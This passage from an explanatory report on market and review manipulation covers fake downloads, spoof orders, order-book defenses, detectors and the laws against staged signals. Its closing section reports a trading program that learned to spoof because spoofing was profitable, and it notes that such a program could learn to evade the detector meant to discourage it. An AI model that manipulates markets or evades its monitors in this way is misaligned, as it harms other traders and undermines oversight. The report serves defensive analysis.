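There is less evidence about training. Hussain and Nielbo cite work in which targeted training data made models less likely to agree with users who were wrong, but note that it didn't measure the downside of standing firm. Like a prompt, such training could make a model less likely to follow correct peers as well as wrong ones, so tests should include both. Defenses against persuasive text don't solve the problem either. Sneh and colleagues paraphrased tool descriptions and filtered out wording to which a language model assigns low probability, but a fake download count would survive both.

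### Why immunity is out of reach

There is a simple argument that any agent able to learn from behavior can be deceived by it. Such an agent sometimes changes its choice because of a signal. If someone can fake that signal and the agent can't tell, they can lead it to a worse choice.

The first premise is true by definition, and giving it up reduces accuracy. In the cascade model with no fakes and hints that are right 70 percent of the time, people who join an established cascade are right 84 percent of the time, while someone who ignores everyone else is right 70 percent of the time. By the same formulas, even followers who don't suspect any fakes do better than someone who ignores everyone else until about 31 percent of arrivals are fake, or about 25 percent if fakes appear only on bad items.

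Some signals are harder to fake than others. Almost anyone can fake a download, but a manipulator can't easily fake the result of a test the agent runs itself, or the opinions of a few trusted people whose identities the manipulator doesn't know.

The last premise, that the agent can't tell informed actors from fakes, is strongest for new sources and weakens as they build up a record. To keep the chance of being fooled by a lucky guesser below 1 percent, the agent would have to require 17 correct yes-or-no answers in a row if there were 1,000 guessers, or 27 if there were a million. No record is long enough if the number of fakes is unlimited. Resnick and Sami prove a corresponding result for recommender systems, showing that a system that can withstand unlimited fake identities has to discard all the information from honest raters.

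The argument therefore shows that a manipulator can sometimes fool a learning agent, but not that the manipulator can do so often, make a profit, or cause the agent large losses. The frequency, profit and losses depend on how much the agent risks on each signal, which its designer controls. A shopping program that spends at most $50 a month on sellers it knows only from their ratings can't lose more than $50 a month on those purchases, however convincing the fakes are. The designer can set this limit without estimating the share of fakes or anticipating the manipulator's methods.

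The limit only works if it covers everything the agent could lose. A malicious email skill may be free to install, so for software the limit should apply to what the program can access.

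## Defenses in markets, registries and law

A spending limit protects only the agent that has one, but the exchange, shop or registry where a signal appears can protect every follower at once. It can charge for orders or accounts, check who is behind them, withhold details, and delete fakes. Governments can also fine or imprison manipulators. In the formula for the manipulator's profit, *R* × *S* − *C* − *qF*, withholding details reduces the followers' response *R*, charges raise the cost *C*, and detection and law raise the expected penalty *qF*. These defenses usually burden honest users too.

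### Hiding the best prices

Spoofers use the best bid and ask to decide where to place their fake orders. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) proposes that exchanges hide the best few price levels on each side of the order book. Suppose there are bids at $99, $98, $97 and $96, and the exchange hides the best two. A fake bid just below $99 would also be hidden, so the spoofer has to place it below $97, further from the current price.

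One study simulated markets with 64 ordinary traders and one potential spoofer, hiding one, two or four price levels of the order book. When the ordinary traders did not change their strategies, hiding levels greatly reduced both the price distortion and the spoofer's extra profit.

When everyone could change strategy, the benefit of hiding levels of the order book depended on how much the asset's value fluctuated. With small or moderate fluctuations, ordinary traders earned more when the exchange hid one or two levels than when it showed the whole book. Spoofing usually became less common and sometimes stopped. With large fluctuations, hiding even a little did more harm than good, because hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. Hiding four levels could also lead many traders to stop using the book.

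This defense has a serious drawback because it hides the most useful orders from everyone. An individual trader can instead ignore only the price level behind those orders, without reducing the information available to others.

A spoofer might also try to discover the hidden prices with small test orders. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk outweigh the gains. But in their simulations, spoofers who tested often enough did earn more. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the chance that frequent test orders would attract investigators, which the simulated profits don't include.

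### Charging for canceled orders

Some researchers have proposed charging traders a fee for canceling orders, but others warn that this would drive away the market makers who keep trading costs low. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that traders cancel 95 percent of orders on Nasdaq, half of them within a second.

At that rate, a market maker cancels about 19 shares for every share it trades. If it earns half a cent per share, as it might on a stock with a one-cent spread, a fee of 0.026 cents per canceled share would take all of its earnings. A spoofer who displayed 20,000 fake shares to gain $12 on a large sale would pay about $5.30. A uniform fee could therefore wipe out honest market makers' earnings before it stopped the spoofer.

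### Capping what one account can display

Brokers and exchanges can also limit the orders that one account displays. In November 2026, Nandi and colleagues tested such limits in their simulator, TradeGauntlet. One limit capped an account's orders on each side at twice the quantity normally available at the best price.

The researchers used a computer search to look for misleading strategies that worked with and without the cap. They measured how much each strategy gained because prices responded to its orders. The table shows how much the cap reduced this gain under three assumptions about how strongly prices respond, two of them based on the researchers' estimates for real stocks.

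| Price response | Original search | Best strategies from all searches | Only orders near the best price affect prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (a stress test) | 37% | 37% | 16% |
| Estimated for Microsoft | 6% | 44% | none |
| Estimated for Intel | none | 39% | 24% |

The middle column is only a rough guide, because the researchers picked the best strategies after seeing their test scores. The last column may be the most realistic, since distant orders hardly moved prices in a separate simulator.

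Halving the cap removed roughly half to two-thirds of the gain, but it shut large market makers out almost entirely and caused a program buying a fixed quantity on a schedule to complete 20 percentage points less of its order. The looser cap had almost no effect on that program or on a small market maker.

The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a legitimate market-making task. The full set of order checks reduced its two-sided trades (the quantity it both bought and sold) by about 15 percent. The cap caused only 9 of the 89 rejections, while 63 came from a limit on how many price levels the model could use at once and 16 from a ban on trading with itself. An exchange might therefore keep the cap and relax the price-level limit at little risk to honest traders, although the study didn't test that combination on Sonnet.

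A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct was a simpler way to reduce accidental self-trades. Without order checks, it cut the sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself from 10 of 30 to 2 of 30, with no detectable loss of trades. Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely traded with itself anyway, and the reminder reduced its trades by about a fifth with no detectable benefit.

### Detecting manipulation afterward

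Surveillance programs look for suspicious patterns in orders that an exchange has already accepted. A lack of alerts can be misleading if the exchange also limits orders. For example, if an account can't display more than twice the normal quantity, an alert set at three times the normal quantity will never trigger, however the account behaves. Nandi and colleagues warn against treating a lack of alerts in such cases as evidence that a trading agent complies with the rules.

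Manipulators can adapt to any fixed set of rules. The study's hand-written rules flagged none of the 500 legitimate sessions, but they missed all 2,400 sessions of the strategies that the search had found. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400, but it also flagged 15 of the 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. It flagged none of the 400 sessions by other honest traders.

The perfect detection rate is probably too optimistic, because the detector was trained on the same kind of strategies it was tested on. Even if it caught every manipulative session, most of its alerts about large traders could be false. If one in 1,000 of their sessions were manipulative, the detector would flag about 150 honest sessions for each manipulative one. Investigators could use its alerts to decide where to look, but not to punish anyone automatically.

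Fabre and Challet's test of cryptocurrency orders doesn't require guessing at intent and is fast enough to use during trading. But it flags so many large orders that an exchange would still need other evidence to decide which ones to investigate.

### Safeguards in shops and registries

A shop can limit reviews to people who bought the product. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Hotels with more to gain from fake reviews had relatively more positive reviews on TripAdvisor, and their neighbors had relatively more negative ones. This suggests that requiring a purchase reduces faking, although it doesn't show that Expedia's reviews were all genuine.

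The requirement may cost a seller very little. Suppose a kettle sells for $30 and the shop takes a 15 percent commission. A seller who secretly buys its own kettle loses only the $4.50 commission, so 17 fake reviews cost $76.50, plus any shipping. In the earlier example based on Allouah and colleagues' formula, 17 five-star reviews raised a product's chance of selection by Claude Sonnet 4 from 10 to 16 percent. If 1,000 such agents considered the kettle each month and the seller made $10 on each sale, the reviews would earn the seller an extra $600 a month.

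Sellers can also pay real customers for reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), by Sherry He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The products' ratings and sales ranks improved, but the effect disappeared after about a month. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor. A month of extra sales may still make the scheme profitable.

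Registries of free software can't verify purchases, because their users don't buy anything. They can limit how many downloads they count from one account or address, but ClawHub's limit didn't work. Ignoring new accounts mostly delays manipulation. With a 90-day waiting period, a manipulator who opens 1,000 accounts today can use them all in three months, and honest newcomers are ignored for just as long.

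Deleting fakes after they have influenced agents only partly undoes the damage. Suppose 30 fake recommendations lead 300 agents to recommend a song. If the site deletes the 30, the song still has the 300, and later agents will keep following them. To undo the cascade, the site would also have to discount the recommendations of honest agents that had seen the false count. Fast removal also matters for malware, because most of the GitHub projects with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

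Registries can also show less precise download counts, such as "1,000+" instead of 1,437. Fake downloads then have no visible effect unless they bring a product to the next threshold. But a product with 990 downloads needs only ten more to reach 1,000, so rounding can give a few fake downloads more effect than they would have on an exact count. The registry also has to use rounded counts to rank search results, or small differences that agents can't see will still influence them through the rankings. Hashemi and colleagues didn't test rounded counts.

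### Why cheap identities undo these safeguards

Counting accounts is useful only if one person can't easily have many. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that in a computer network without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pass for several, except under unrealistic conditions.

For example, a network might ask each member to solve a puzzle that takes one computer a minute. An attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass for 500 members. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same computers to create any number of identities.

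A shop or registry is a central authority, so the proof doesn't rule out a solution there, such as checking passports. Many sites ask for little more than an email address because stricter checks would discourage honest users and require them to give up privacy. Even passport checks don't stop a manipulator from paying people to use their accounts.

The number of times a manipulator can use each account also matters:

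cost of one fake signal = cost of an account / number of uses before removal + cost of each use

If an account costs $5 and can leave 500 free ratings, each rating costs 1 cent. If the site usually removes the account after four ratings, each costs $1.25. Identity checks and detection therefore work better together. A site gains little from making accounts expensive if it never removes fake ones, or from removing them quickly if their owners can open new ones for free.

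### Three laws against staged signals

Legal penalties can deter manipulators who would otherwise profit, but each law covers only some kinds of staged signal. The table compares three of these laws. Its entries on machines and AI agents are partly interpretation, because the laws rarely address them directly.

| Law | Does it cover signals staged for a machine? | Does it require intent? | Who is liable if an AI agent did it? |
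|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Yes, for orders on futures exchanges | Yes, the intent to cancel | Anyone who intended it; otherwise unclear |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Probably | Not for administrative penalties | Probably the person or firm trading through it |
| US rule on fake reviews and social-media indicators | Probably, if people also rely on them | Usually not; it is enough that a buyer or seller of fake indicators should have known | Probably the business using it |

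#### The American ban on spoofing

Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010. Under the definition in *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a trader spoofs by placing an order they plan to cancel before anyone accepts it. The definition doesn't mention who sees the order, so prosecutors don't have to show that it misled a human.

Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under the ban, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2017). He had commissioned a program that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, to create an illusion of supply or demand. The program's designer testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy", Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017) reports. Coscia was sentenced to 36 months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

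The Seventh Circuit has since confirmed that spoofing can also be fraud. In *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025), three former precious-metals traders at JPMorgan appealed their convictions, arguing that the people who traded with them had received exactly what they paid for. The court rejected this argument because a spoof order falsely signals an intention to trade. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose commentary advises defendants, objects that anyone could have accepted the orders and the traders would have had to honor them.

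The reasoning applies less well to staged trades, because someone who completes a purchase did intend to trade. The Polymarket trader who bought 250,000 shares in a strike on Iran would not have been spoofing under the American definition, even if the purchase was meant to attract copiers. Prosecutors would have to use broader bans on fraud or manipulation. Quinn Emanuel cites a 2001 ruling that an alleged plan to manipulate a share's price did not make otherwise lawful short sales illegal.

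#### The European Union's rules

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, defines manipulation to include any trade, order or other behavior that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The definition doesn't explicitly require that a human receive the signal. A trader can defend a trade or order by showing that there was a legitimate reason for it and that it followed a market practice the regulator accepts.

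Regulators can impose administrative penalties without proving intent. The maximum fine must be at least €5 million for individuals, and at least €15 million or 15 percent of annual turnover for companies. A separate directive requires most EU countries to treat serious, intentional manipulation as a crime.

Norway's Supreme Court acquitted Timber Hill's two customers under an older law, and the country has applied the regulation since 2021. All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the older ban, so a similar trader could still face proceedings today.

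The regulation's examples include people who take a position, comment on the asset in the media and profit from the effect without properly disclosing their interest. That example doesn't cover an investor who buys, says nothing and then sells to programs that copy the purchase. Regulators would have to show that the purchase itself gave a misleading signal, which is difficult when the investor can claim to have changed their mind.

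#### Fake reviews and bought popularity

A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including reviews by people who don't exist, and the sale or purchase of fake indicators of social-media influence, such as followers, views and likes from bots or hijacked accounts. The ban on fake indicators applies to sellers and buyers who knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, if the indicators misrepresent, or can misrepresent, someone's influence for a commercial purpose. Civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, but a court can impose them only if the business knew, or circumstances implied that it knew, that it was breaking the rule.

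A fake review written to influence shopping agents would probably break the rule, since people can read it too. It is less clear whether the rule covers a rating that only programs can see, because the rule describes indicators as metrics that the public uses to judge influence.

The FTC rule's coverage of software and science is also uncertain. GitHub stars resemble likes, so a company that bought them to attract investors could well be liable. The rule's examples don't include download counts, and academic citations seem further from its subject. It doesn't specifically cover staged purchases that earn a product a best-seller label either. The FTC could still challenge these practices under its general power to stop deceptive conduct, but it would have to show that they were likely to mislead consumers.

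### When an AI agent is the manipulator

Coscia's program did what he had asked for, so its design was evidence of his intent. Byrd trained a program that learned to spoof only because spoofing was profitable. If a trading firm ran such a program without knowing what it had learned, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone intended to cancel the orders. Their case would be stronger if the firm had noticed the spoofing and kept the program running.

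American regulators are still discussing how their rules apply to AI agents. At a forum on October 28, 2026, Michael Selig, who chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked who is responsible for an agent's actions and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency to pay for groceries. Current rules assume that regulators can identify each market participant and its role. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig also asked the industry for suggestions.

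Regulators can avoid the question of what an agent intended by requiring firms to control it, because a firm can violate such a duty even if no one there wanted to manipulate anything. The EU already requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have controls that prevent their systems from breaking the market abuse rules. American brokers must check orders for certain risks before sending them to the stock market, although Nandi and colleagues note that the rule doesn't require caps like the ones they tested.

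Firms can also discourage manipulation during training. Byrd's larger aim was to teach a trading program not to spoof by pairing it with a second program that detected and discouraged spoofing. But the trading program could learn to evade the detector instead of avoiding manipulation, so a firm would need to test it with a detector not used in training.
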